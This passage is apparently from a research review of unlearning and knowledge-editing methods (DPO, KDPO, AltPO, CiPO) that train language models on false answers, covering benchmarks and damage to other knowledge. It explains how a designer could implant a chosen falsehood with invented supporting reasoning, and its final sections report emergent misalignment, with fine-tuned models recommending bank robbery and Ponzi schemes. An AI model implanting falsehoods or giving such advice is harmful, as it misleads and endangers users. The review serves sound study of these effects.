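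The effect on general ability was uneven. Llama 3's TriviaQA score fell by more than half and its TruthfulQA score by 5.3 points, while MMLU fell only from 65.7 to 64.1 and Big-Bench Hard from 42.3 to 42.0. Jin and colleagues suggest that DPO rewards the model for fabricating, which encourages it to make things up elsewhere. That would explain why recall suffered much more than reasoning.

Some of the drop in DPO's TriviaQA score could come from longer answers. The F1 scoring penalises superfluous words as well as wrong ones, and the DPO model sometimes wrote a full sentence where the original model had given a word or a date. Refusal training raised the TriviaQA score to 59.3, presumably by shortening the answers, since it can't have taught the model any trivia. Answer length can't explain the drop on TruthfulQA, which is multiple choice, but NPO and refusal training also lowered that score,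 by 1.9 points each.

With LoRA, DPO lowered Llama 3's target score by only 10 points and did not lower its TriviaQA score. NPO with LoRA gave almost the same results, with scores of 69.7 on the target and 86.7 on neighbouring facts. When the weights changed this little, the invented biographies made hardly any difference, good or bad.

The results for Phi-3 only partly match those for Llama 3. DPO again halved knowledge of the target and reduced neighbouring knowledge more than NPO or gradient ascent did. But the TriviaQA score stayed at 15.1. Such a low starting score is hard to interpret, given that Phi-3 nearly matched Llama 3 on MMLU. Phi-3 also started with a much lower target score, partly because Jin and colleagues used Llama 3 to select the probes.

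These scores probably overstate how much each method removed. Singh and colleagues retested Phi-3 on RWKU with nine paraphrases of every question, some preceded by unrelated questions and answers. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version. By this standard, several unlearning methods left the model knowing far more about the targets than it had appeared to know when asked each question once. Part of the increase comes from giving the model more attempts, since the score also rose for the model without unlearning.

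Jin and colleagues also measured the model's loss on genuine passages about the target, such as a paragraph on King's birth and parents, and on passages about unrelated subjects. A higher loss means that the model gives the text a lower probability. If training had erased the model's knowledge of the person, the loss should have risen sharply only on passages about the target. After full DPO on Llama 3, it rose from 226.7 to 243.6 on those passages and from 230.4 to 240.8 on unrelated ones. Gradient ascent on real Wikipedia text raised it to 1,640.9 on passages about the target and 766.2 on unrelated ones. DPO had changed many of the model's answers but left the true passages nearly as probable as before, relative to unrelated text.

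### Ten to fifty people at once

Jin and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3 forget 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 people in a single run. DPO and NPO failed, leaving scores on both the targets and the neighbouring facts close to where they had started. Gradient ascent began to severely damage the model at 30 people. Refusal training was the most stable method.

But these runs went through the data twice instead of three times, and Jin and colleagues lowered the learning rates to keep the models from collapsing. The failure may therefore reflect these cautious settings as much as any limit on the number of people whose facts DPO can replace. Stronger training might have removed more of the targeted knowledge, but judging by the damage from targeting one person, it could also have destroyed much of the models' other knowledge.

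### What the model answered instead

All the RWKU scores measure the loss of the true answer. On a probe that asks for a birth year, a model scores zero whether it gives a false year, a refusal or a string of nonsense. The only direct evidence of what replaced the true answer is a small set of case studies, in which Jin and colleagues print the answers of differently trained versions of Llama 3.

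The case studies include nine probes about the targets themselves, and the DPO model still answered five of them correctly. It gave Mark Cuban's birthplace, named *Shark Tank* as his television programme, and identified Indiana University as the university he transferred to. It also gave the correct school for Taylor Swift and stage name for the rapper 50 Cent.

The four wrong answers have little in common. Only one, 1920 as Warren Buffett's birth year, looks like a fact from an alternative biography. Asked to name a 1961 film that Marlon Brando directed and starred in, the model answered *A Streetcar Named Desire*, a real Brando film from ten years earlier, instead of *One-Eyed Jacks*. It attributed Alanis Morissette's song "You Oughta Know" to "AlanisNashe". Asked for the great-granddaughter of the hotelier Conrad Hilton, it gave a circular answer about the daughters of various Barron Hiltons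 instead of naming Paris Hilton.

So the model may not have learnt even Buffett's new birth year from its training texts. An invented biography could have contained 1920, or training could have made the true year less likely and a similar date more likely, through likelihood displacement. "AlanisNashe" looks more like a result of this displacement.

In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues trained four neighbouring layers of the model at a time. Training the early layers removed more knowledge of the target than training later ones. The early layers may store more facts, but Jin and colleagues also raise the possibility that the training distorted the meaning of words connected with the person. In that case, a model would get Buffett's birth year wrong because its representation of him had become less clear, not because it had acquired a new belief about the year.

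The case studies also contain four probes on neighbouring facts, and the DPO model answered three correctly. It got the original name of Cuban's company Broadcast.com wrong, giving "Broadcast.com, Inc." instead of AudioNet. Its correct answers were sometimes chattier than the original model's. For example, it said Yahoo! had paid "a whopping $5.7 billion" for the company. The model may have picked up some of the style of the invented biographies, as well as their inaccuracy, from training on them. Thirteen answers are too few to establish that, or to estimate how often DPO produces a plausible falsehood, but they show that an average target score of 41.9 can include correct answers, confused answers and fluent errors.

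A later, larger experiment confirms that RWKU scores do not show how a model behaves. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) used reinforcement learning with several different rewards to make Qwen2.5 models forget people from RWKU. In the three-billion-parameter model, a reward that discouraged refusals typically lowered the RWKU target score by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a reward for refusing lowered it by 0.26. On separate test questions, however, the model rewarded for refusing refused or avoided nearly everything, while the model discouraged from refusing did so about a third of the time and nearly always gave a useful answer on the broader topic. Balbastre and colleagues did not test DPO, but RWKU scores are ambiguous in the same way for any method.

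To test whether DPO had implanted a particular falsehood, an experimenter would need invented biographies that all agree and a count of how often the model repeats their claims. Most of the RWKU probes could be reused with a different answer key. For Buffett, the experimenter would mark 1920 as correct, then ask for the year in Spanish, in a multiple-choice question and in a fill-in-the-blank sentence.

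## Pairs for single facts, answers and chains of reasoning

The RWKU pairs were whole biographies, so training discouraged dozens of true details at once without favouring any particular replacement. Three other designs use more carefully built pairs. KDPO changes one fact at a time, AltPO replaces the answers to a list of questions, and CiPO also replaces the reasoning that leads to each answer.

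### KDPO and the Messi example

Rozner and colleagues edited single facts with a modified form of DPO called knowledge direct preference optimisation (KDPO). The editor supplies a prompt and a new answer, such as "Lionel Messi was born in the city of" and "Milan, Italy". Training runs in cycles of eight steps, with at most ten cycles per fact. At the start of each cycle, the software uses the model's current answer as the rejected one, or stops training if that answer already matches the new fact. The average edit took four cycles and 29 steps.

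KDPO updates the rejected answer each cycle, which addresses a weakness of fixed pairs. If a model trained to give "Boston" as Stephen King's birthplace started answering "Bangor" instead, a fixed pair would keep pushing down "Portland". In KDPO, "Bangor" would become the rejected answer in the next cycle.

The rejected answer isn't quite what the model would write if left alone. For Messi, that would be "Rosario, Argentina". KDPO instead has the model predict each word after the preceding words of the new answer, a technique known as teacher forcing. If each word is one token, the steps are:

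1. After "Lionel Messi was born in the city of", the model predicts "Rosario", where the new answer has "Milan".
2. After "Lionel Messi was born in the city of Milan", the model predicts "Italy", because it knows where Milan is. The new answer also has "Italy".

The resulting pair is "Milan, Italy" against "Rosario, Italy". KDPO's loss is like the DPO loss, except that it computes the probability of every rejected word in the context of the new answer. "Italy" after "Milan" therefore has the same probability in both halves of the loss and cancels out, so the loss only raises the probability of "Milan" and lowers that of "Rosario". Plain DPO would also lower the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which could damage the model's knowledge that Rosario is in Argentina.

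The words don't always cancel. If the model associated Messi with Argentina so strongly that it predicted "Argentina" even after "Milan", training would have to make "Italy" more likely than "Argentina".

Rozner and colleagues also trained only one layer of the model, and before each edit they copied the current model to use as the reference. In a run of 500 edits, the reference for the last edit already includes the previous 499. The reference therefore limits how far a single edit can move the model, but not how far the whole series can.

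### Results after 500 edits

The table gives scores for Llama 2 7B after 500 counterfactual edits about popular Wikipedia subjects, made one after another and tested at the end. Edit success covers the original questions and paraphrases of them, portability covers the consequences of the edited facts, and locality covers unrelated knowledge. The last row is for a form of SFT that trains one layer on the new answer alone.

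| Method | Edit success | Portability | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | – | – | 41.2 |
| KDPO | 92.8 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 38.8 |
| Plain DPO | 80.6 | 39.9 | 28.0 | 35.7 |
| SFT on one layer | 93.5 | 44.4 | 18.1 | 31.9 |

SFT implanted the false answers as effectively as KDPO but disturbed much more of the model's other knowledge. KDPO still changed many answers that should have stayed the same, as its locality score of 47.8 shows.

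After 100 edits, plain DPO did almost as well as KDPO. It scored 88.5 on edit success, 47.1 on portability and 50.4 on locality, against 92.4, 47.7 and 52.9 for KDPO. In a separate run of 100 edits on another dataset, neither method lowered the MMLU score. KDPO's extra precision seems to matter mainly when small amounts of damage accumulate over hundreds of edits, so someone implanting a handful of false claims would gain little from it.

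The edit success scores may be too high. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, point out that researchers in this field usually apply teacher forcing during testing as well as training. To check for "Milan, Italy", the tester supplies "Milan", looks at whether the model predicts "Italy", and cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. Six editing methods that had scored about 96% this way averaged 38.5% when the edited models had to answer ordinary questions unaided. The one-layer SFT method's score fell less than most, from 100% to 86.7% on counterfactual edits to a chat version of Llama 2 7B.

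Yang and colleagues did not test KDPO, but Rozner and colleagues took their metrics from the same line of work. Some of the answers printed in the Rozner paper also look like the result of teacher forcing. When asked which network first aired a comedy show, the model trained with plain DPO answered "NationalBC" instead of the target, "NBC".

### Portability and missing consequences

*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced portability, a measure of whether an edit carries over to related questions. For example, a model edited to say that Messi was born in Milan should also say that he was born in Italy. Some of the questions refer to the subject by another name or description, some reverse the relation, for instance by asking for a footballer born in Milan, and the rest need one further step of reasoning. In an example from the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*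 (2023), a model edited to name a different US president should also give the new president's party.

KDPO's portability of 46.3 is half its edit success. The model had typically learnt the new answer, even for paraphrased questions, but had not adjusted much of what should follow from it. A person who sincerely believed that Messi was born in Milan would not say that he was born in Argentina.

However, the score averages questions about aliases with questions that need reasoning, so it isn't the share of inferences that the model gets right. A model can also fail a reasoning question because it lacks the second fact, or answer it correctly without reasoning. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models answered some multi-step questions with the edited answer even before editing, perhaps because they had memorised it. Most editing methods then lowered the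 score. Similarly, a model may have learnt "Messi was born in Argentina" separately from "Messi was born in Rosario", in which case changing the city wouldn't change the country.

The KDPO loss has no term for these related questions, so training does not directly teach the model what follows from the new fact. Models can often work this out when the new fact is in the prompt, though. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), methods that changed the weights often failed to update related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

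KDPO scored higher than plain DPO on both locality and portability, so the table shows no sign of a trade-off between making an edit precise and carrying it through to its consequences. Individual portability figures deserve some caution, though, because KDPO's score on counterfactual edits rose from 31.2 after 100 edits to 60.4 after 500 for Llama 3 8B, but fell for the three other large models.

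### AltPO and plausible alternatives

In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) introduced an unlearning method called alternate preference optimisation (AltPO). They developed it because methods that only lower the probability of the true answer often make models produce nonsense. They tested it on TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious authors. On a question whose correct answer was that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer, a model trained with NPO gave a string of fragments such as "San's his el friend". Zhang and colleagues had printed a fluent false answer from an NPO model, but such models evidently do not always answer fluently.

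Even if nobody wants the true answer, nonsense makes the model less useful and shows outsiders which subjects somebody has tried to remove. Training the model to say "I don't know" gives it a specific answer to learn, but that answer is the same for every question and very different from the original answers. Mekala and colleagues argue that this requires larger changes to the weights and makes training unstable.

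For AltPO, the developer supplies the questions to forget with their original answers, as well as a set of other questions whose answers the model should keep. The model itself then writes five alternatives to each original answer, with instructions to change the details but stay plausible. For a question about both of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, one alternative made the father a florist and the mother a renowned chef, and another made them a dentist and a financial adviser. Each alternative becomes the chosen answer in a pair, with the original answer as the rejected one throughout. The objective is

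L_AltPO = average of L_DPO(alternative, original) + w · L_SFT(answers to keep)

L_DPO is the DPO loss multiplied by a constant, the average runs over the alternatives, and w sets how strongly training protects the other answers. The DPO run on RWKU had no protective term, and Mekala and colleagues think this is why the model also fabricated facts about other people.

TOFU compares the resulting model with one that never saw the authors to be forgotten. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models in how likely they find true answers relative to false ones. A value above 0.05 counts as success, because the test can't tell the models apart. Mekala and colleagues added a measure of their own, the share of answers about forgotten authors that GPT-4o mini judged coherent and consistent with the question. These are the results for Llama 2 7B after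 forgetting a tenth of the authors:

| Method | Forget quality | Utility on other subjects | Sensible answers about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 × 10^−20 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

AltPO was about as good as NPO at making the model forget, and it produced far more sensible answers, although NPO scored 0.52 for sensible answers in a second table in the paper. The utility score covers only real authors, general facts and the fictitious authors the model was meant to remember. The next section describes wider tests from 2026.

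Mekala and colleagues also trained a model on the alternatives without rejecting the original answers. Forget quality stayed near zero, at about 10^−15 with SFT and 10^−12 with a DPO-style loss. The model had learnt to give false answers but still assigned unusually high probability to the true ones. This suggests that the rejected answer in each pair is mainly what displaces the truth, while the chosen answer keeps the output fluent.

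Training on more alternatives per question lowers the probability that the model gives its answers. For questions about forgotten authors, the average was 0.87 with one alternative, 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten. Mekala and colleagues prefer several alternatives because a model that confidently repeats a single invented answer spreads misinformation. A developer who wanted to implant a falsehood would choose a single alternative for the same reason. With five, the result is hard to predict. After AltPO, the model said that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a well-known actor and her mother a military officer, which matches none of the five alternatives that the paper prints for that question.

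Later comparisons were less favourable to AltPO as an unlearning method. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a forget quality of 0.58 in the best of five runs on the same share of authors. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) gave eight methods equal tuning and scored AltPO at 0.15 overall, against 0.53 for the best. AltPO preserved utility well, but it scored 0.63 on removing the original answers, whereas a model that had never seen them scored 0.31. Training against the true answers had probably made them detectably less likely than they would be for a model with no knowledge of the authors. However, the ranking depended heavily on how the benchmark combined its scores.

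### Why changing only the answer fails for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the true fact can appear there. When working out Daniel Defoe's birth year, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, mentioned 1660 several times before giving it as the answer. Training only the final answer would leave those mentions in place. Anyone who could read the reasoning would see them, and they could lead the model back to the true answer.

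To measure this, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added chains of reasoning to TOFU. They trained the same DeepSeek model on the fictitious authors, then trained it to give "I don't know" as its final answer to questions about 1% of them, leaving the reasoning out of the loss. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, the answers scored 0.92 and the reasoning 0.08. With methods that also changed the reasoning, some models that appeared to have forgotten an answer gave it again when Yoon and colleagues forced them to skip the reasoning.

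Similar problems affect knowledge editing. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an edited reasoning model can produce the right next word and still return to the old fact as it reasons, or invent an explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one. *CRANE* (2026) studied models that process images and text, and found that the models sometimes rejected the implanted fact in their reasoning because the picture contradicted it. Standard tests of edited models missed these failures because they didn't examine the reasoning.

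### CiPO and false chains of reasoning

Counterfactual unlearning through iterative preference optimisation (*CiPO*; Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) trains a model on a false answer together with reasoning that supports it. The method starts with questions and their true answers, plus a set of other questions to protect. The model first writes a plausible false answer to each question. Given a second prompt that presents this answer as true, it writes short, confident reasoning that leads to it.

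One R-TOFU question asks for the name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The original answer is Wei-Jun Chen, and the false one is Shun-Lin Kao. The false chain is written as if the model recalls Kao, confirms his date and place of birth, and mentions two of his books on leadership. Li and colleagues call such chains logically valid, and the conclusion does follow from the steps. But the crucial step is an invented memory, and the chain adds supporting falsehoods that the answer alone would not contain.

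Training begins with a few rounds of SFT on the false chains and answers. After that, the model answers the questions afresh in every round, and its current reasoning and answer become the rejected half of the pair. The chosen half stays the same. The preference loss is SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference model:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) log π(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) log π(rejected) − γ )

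The vertical bars give the length of each response in tokens, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't dominate merely because it is long. γ is the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. Li and colleagues left out the reference model because it still contains the association they want to remove. The full loss adds an SFT term for the false chains and one to preserve other knowledge.

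The table compares CiPO with a method that trains only the final answer towards "I don't know". The first three rows come from R-TOFU, with 1% of the authors as targets. The other rows come from 260 questions about real public figures, half of them targets. Both tests used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Measure | Before | CiPO | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting in answers (higher is better) | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
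| Forgetting in reasoning (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Correct answers about target facts | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Target facts leaked in reasoning | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Correct answers about other facts | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Changing only the answer made the model refuse almost everything, while its reasoning still revealed the facts. CiPO reduced these leaks and preserved the other facts, and results were similar on a second reasoning model. But after CiPO the model still answered about a third of the target questions correctly, so Li and colleagues overstate when they write that CiPO removes the knowledge completely.

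Li and colleagues had rejected the public R-TOFU model because it was already broken, with a GSM8K score of zero and an MMLU score of 0.236. Most of the rival methods ended up with almost exactly those scores. This could be a coincidence, because any collapsed model would score about that on MMLU, where random guessing gives 0.25. But the match is still a reason not to read much into CiPO's advantage in general ability.

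SFT on the false chains alone caused almost no forgetting, as with AltPO's alternatives. Of the changes Li and colleagues tried, removing the preference loss weakened forgetting the most. Using the same rejected responses throughout also weakened it substantially.

### Fixed and renewed rejected answers

KDPO and CiPO use on-policy rejected answers, meaning ones generated by the current model, whereas AltPO's are fixed. Generating new rejected answers as the model changes should weaken the squeezing effect, because on-policy answers are still likely under the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point for ordinary preference data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise attributes the harm to rejected answers that have already become very unlikely.

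However, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) contains a theorem that DPO with fixed chosen answers and on-policy rejected ones approximates SFT on the chosen answers. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that SFT alone barely removed the truth. One reason to expect the approximation is that the gradient of log π(y) averages to zero over random samples from the model, so if all pairs have equal weight, the gradients from the rejected answers tend to cancel out. KDPO doesn't use random samples, because it always takes the most likely word. CiPO's loss gives more weight to pairs whose rejected response is likely. The theorem may therefore describe neither method well.

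The chosen answers could in principle be on-policy too. In *3D-Properties* (2024), DPO worked best when both answers came from the model being trained. This is difficult when the chosen answer is false, because the model seldom gives that answer without being told to. AltPO and CiPO partly solve this by instructing the model to write the false answers, which keeps them in the model's own style.

### What the designer supplies and gets

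| | KDPO | AltPO | CiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer supplies | A prompt and the exact false answer | Questions, true answers and data to protect | Questions, true answers and data to protect |
| Source of the falsehood | The designer | The model, in five versions | The model, in one version with reasoning |
| Rejected answer | Current answer, renewed each cycle | Original answer, fixed | Current reasoning and answer, renewed each round |
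| Resulting falsehood | One exact claim | Any of several claims, or a new one | One claim with a supporting story |

KDPO gives the designer the most control over the claim, and it is the only one of these methods tested for how often the model produced the intended falsehood. Mekala and colleagues measured whether the true answer was gone and whether the new one made sense. Li and colleagues measured traces of the truth in answers and reasoning, so their scores don't show how often the model named Shun-Lin Kao.

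AltPO and CiPO let the model choose the falsehood, but a designer could easily choose it instead. In AltPO, the designer would write a single alternative by hand. In CiPO, the designer would skip the first prompt and put a false answer of their choice in the second, and the model would then write the reasoning for it.

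## Damage to knowledge outside the target

The 2024 RWKU scores and KDPO's locality scores suggested that training on false answers also damages knowledge outside the target. In 2026, Ye and colleagues measured this damage by applying seven unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, with the 200 public figures in RWKU as targets. In every run, they trained LoRA adapters with the same rank and on the same matrices as Jin and colleagues.

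### Retain cost

Wrecking a model would also make it forget the target, so low accuracy on the target proves little by itself. Ye and colleagues therefore divide the unwanted loss by the wanted one:

retain cost = accuracy lost on other facts / accuracy lost on the target

The other facts are the neighbouring facts in RWKU. A cost of 1 means the model loses as much accuracy on these facts as on the target. The accuracies in the table are for Llama 3.

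| Training | Target | Other facts | Retain cost, Llama 3 | Retain cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| SFT on refusals | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DPO towards false biographies | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
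| SFT on false biographies | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

(For DPO towards refusals, the printed accuracies give a cost of 0.49 rather than 0.54, which leaves the order unchanged.)

On both models, the three methods that train on false content do the most damage to other knowledge relative to the target knowledge they remove. DPO towards false biographies and NPO removed almost the same amount of target knowledge from Llama 3 (0.555 and 0.572). But Llama 3 lost 0.511 on the other facts with DPO and only 0.189 with NPO, so the difference between these two methods doesn't depend on using a ratio.

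Both DPO runs used the model's original description of the person as the rejected answer, but one run used refusals as the chosen answers and the other used false biographies. Damage to knowledge outside the target was 0.54 with refusals and 0.92 with false biographies. Falsity may not be the only reason for the difference, because refusals are also much shorter than biographies and vary little from one pair to the next.

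The figure of 1.30 for SFT is less reliable because that run lowered accuracy on the target by only 0.299, and a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Refusals also count as lost facts in the retained accuracy measure. Ye and colleagues found that refusal training did most of its damage on probes in question form, because the model had started to decline unrelated questions, even though it may have retained the answers.

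In the 2024 experiments, DPO with LoRA had little effect, good or bad. In Ye and colleagues' run with the same kind of adapter, Llama 3 lost more than half its accuracy on neighbouring facts. Presumably they trained harder, in which case LoRA alone doesn't protect other knowledge.

### When the false biographies contradict each other

Ye and colleagues attribute part of the damage to knowledge conflict, their term for inconsistencies among the false biographies. The conflict is explicit if, for example, two biographies give King different birthplaces. It is implicit if the claims don't directly contradict each other but still can't all be true, as when changing King's father in one passage and his grandfather in another produces an impossible family tree.

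To look for such conflicts in training, Ye and colleagues computed the gradient for each passage separately and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of gradients. This is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A negative value means a training step that helps with one passage hurts with the other. They first trained the adapter for 100 steps, because one of the two matrices in a new LoRA adapter contains only zeros, and similarities measured before this training came out near zero for any text.

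Fewer than 10% of gradient pairs had negative similarity when the passages about a person were true, compared with nearly half when the passages were invented independently. Opposing gradients partly cancel out, so the weights can change a lot without converging on any one answer. Ye and colleagues suggest that this disturbs the model's other knowledge.

They then built a set of false passages without conflicts, in three stages:

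1. A program extracts a list of facts about the person, such as the birth date, birthplace, education and family.
2. A language model replaces each fact with a false one, under the condition that the new facts fit together. If the birthplace becomes Beijing, the country has to become China.
3. A language model writes 500 varied passages from the false list. Pattern matching checks each passage against the list, and the model rewrites any that deviate.

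The average similarity between gradients was now 0.694, and almost no pairs had negative similarity. Logical consistency may not be the only cause, since the 500 passages were written from one short list and repeat the same facts, and repetition alone would align their gradients.

Ye and colleagues next trained Llama 3 on mixtures of the consistent and the unconstrained passages, using SFT rather than DPO. The figures below for damage to retained knowledge follow from their scores if the model started with the same accuracies as in the first table.

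| Share of consistent passages | Target | Other facts | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 |

Removing the last tenth of unconstrained passages made the model forget more about the target, cutting accuracy on it from 0.509 to 0.376. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a few conflicting passages weaken the training. However, accuracy on other facts was no better with fully consistent passages than with none, and the TriviaQA score fell from 0.475 to 0.441.

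Conflict can't fully explain the damage, either. Without it, the damage was still 0.65, about twice NPO's. The same SFT method on unconstrained passages caused damage of 1.30 in the main comparison and 0.80 here, so training settings can apparently matter more than removing every contradiction. AltPO also fits the conflict explanation poorly, because it trains on several incompatible answers to each question by design and still caused less damage than DPO on false biographies. However, AltPO differs in other ways, including its use of short answers.

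Contradictions might do less harm in DPO than in SFT, because the rejected biographies still push the model consistently away from the true facts. This is untested, since Ye and colleagues measured gradients only for SFT.

### Does a coherent story take hold better?

The results suggest, but do not directly show, that models adopt a coherent false story more readily than scattered falsehoods. As in the 2024 experiments, the scores measure only how often the model stopped giving true answers, not how often it gave the new false ones.

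Some support comes from a very different experiment. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and all the errors the generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

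The model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% for the correct solution against random errors but only 48.8% against the consistent false rule, so it somewhat favoured the truth only when the errors were random.

The three smaller models, however, showed no preference for the truth in either version. With a different false rule, the correct solution still got 55.6%, so a model can prefer the truth even when the falsehood is consistent. These models also had no earlier knowledge to displace, whereas a model taught a false biography of King already knows the real one.

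### Forgetting or a habit of fabrication

A model can get unrelated questions wrong because it has lost the facts or because it has learnt to make things up. Ye and colleagues argue for the second explanation and call it hallucination spillover. However, they formally define it as a rise in the probability of a wrong answer on unrelated questions. Ordinary forgetting would also meet that definition, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

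They measured this with *HaluEval*, a benchmark from Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023). It contains 30,000 examples for which ChatGPT wrote plausible but false answers, dialogue turns and summaries, plus 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses checked by people, who found hallucinations in 977 of them. In the original test, a model has to say whether a piece of text contains a hallucination.

Ye and colleagues report a "non-hallucination rate" on HaluEval but do not explain how they graded the models, so a lower score could mean either that a model hallucinates more or that it has become worse at spotting hallucinations.

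| Training | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| SFT on refusals | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |
| DPO towards false biographies | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SFT on false biographies | 0.382 | 0.706 |

Hallucination cost is the fall in this rate divided by the accuracy lost on the target. It was 0.97 for DPO towards false biographies on Mistral. On Llama 3 it was 0.47 when calculated from the paper's printed scores, though the paper gives 0.50. NPO's hallucination cost was 0.07 on Mistral and 0.08 on Llama 3.

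Refusal training raised Llama 3's score well above its starting point. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model's new tendency to refuse gave it an unearned advantage. A test that counts fabrications will treat "I don't know" as truthful even if the model could have answered correctly and the user needed the answer. Mistral's score fell after the same training.

The best evidence for a habit of fabrication separate from the loss of knowledge comes from three Mistral runs that did similar damage to neighbouring facts. Accuracy on those facts fell by 0.241 after gradient ascent, 0.250 after SFT on refusals and 0.235 after SFT on false biographies. HaluEval scores fell by 0.047, 0.055 and 0.113 respectively, so training on falsehoods harmed truthfulness roughly twice as much as either of the other methods.

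Training on false biographies made Llama 3 lose more neighbouring knowledge with DPO than with SFT, but its HaluEval score fell less with DPO. If forgetting were the only cause of the drop, the score should have fallen more with DPO. On Mistral, however, the score collapsed with DPO and only dipped with SFT. Each method ran with a single random seed.

After SFT on the unconstrained biographies, Llama 3 also evidently kept much of its knowledge, at least when it only had to pick an answer from a list. It scored 0.634 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with the 0.657 that Jin and colleagues recorded for the model without this training.

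### New facts or false ones

Ye and colleagues' results may have another explanation. An invented life of King is new to the model as well as false, and learning new facts can itself cause hallucination. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes SFT on a mixture of facts the model already knew and facts it did not. Accuracy on known facts outside the training data first reached 93%, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the model began to learn the unfamiliar facts. When the experimenters left the unfamiliar facts out, accuracy stayed stable.

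*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) traces such errors to attention. After learning new facts, a model attends less to the key name in a question and relies more on the surrounding words. The problem was worst when all the training facts of a particular type were new, which is close to what happens when training replaces a person's entire biography. Reintroducing a small amount of known material late in training reduced the hallucinations considerably.

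To separate the effect of false facts from the effect of new ones, an experimenter could train one copy of a model on false biographies and another on true biographies of people the model had never encountered. Ye and colleagues did not do this. The most important comparison is between their two kinds of DPO, and newness could also explain that difference, because the false biographies contain new facts and the refusals contain none.

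### From false answers to bad conduct

Training on wrong answers can change a model's behaviour as well as damage its factual knowledge. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original example, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

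Training on incorrect advice has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used SFT to train GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers, so a model can become misaligned without imitating text from a badly behaved source.

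This damage doesn't take much data, either. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used SFT with LoRA to train OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. The trained model gave misaligned answers to a set of 44 questions about 45% of the time, whereas such answers had been very rare before training. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced a slightly higher rate than training on the full set.

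### SFT and DPO on the same harmful pairs

DPO may be less prone to this problem than SFT. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) made 1,000 preference pairs of medical advice and 1,000 of financial advice, marking the harmful answer as chosen and the sound one as rejected. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B with DPO on the pairs and with SFT on the harmful answers alone. On eight open-ended questions, the SFT models gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, while the DPO models gave none in 800 answers.

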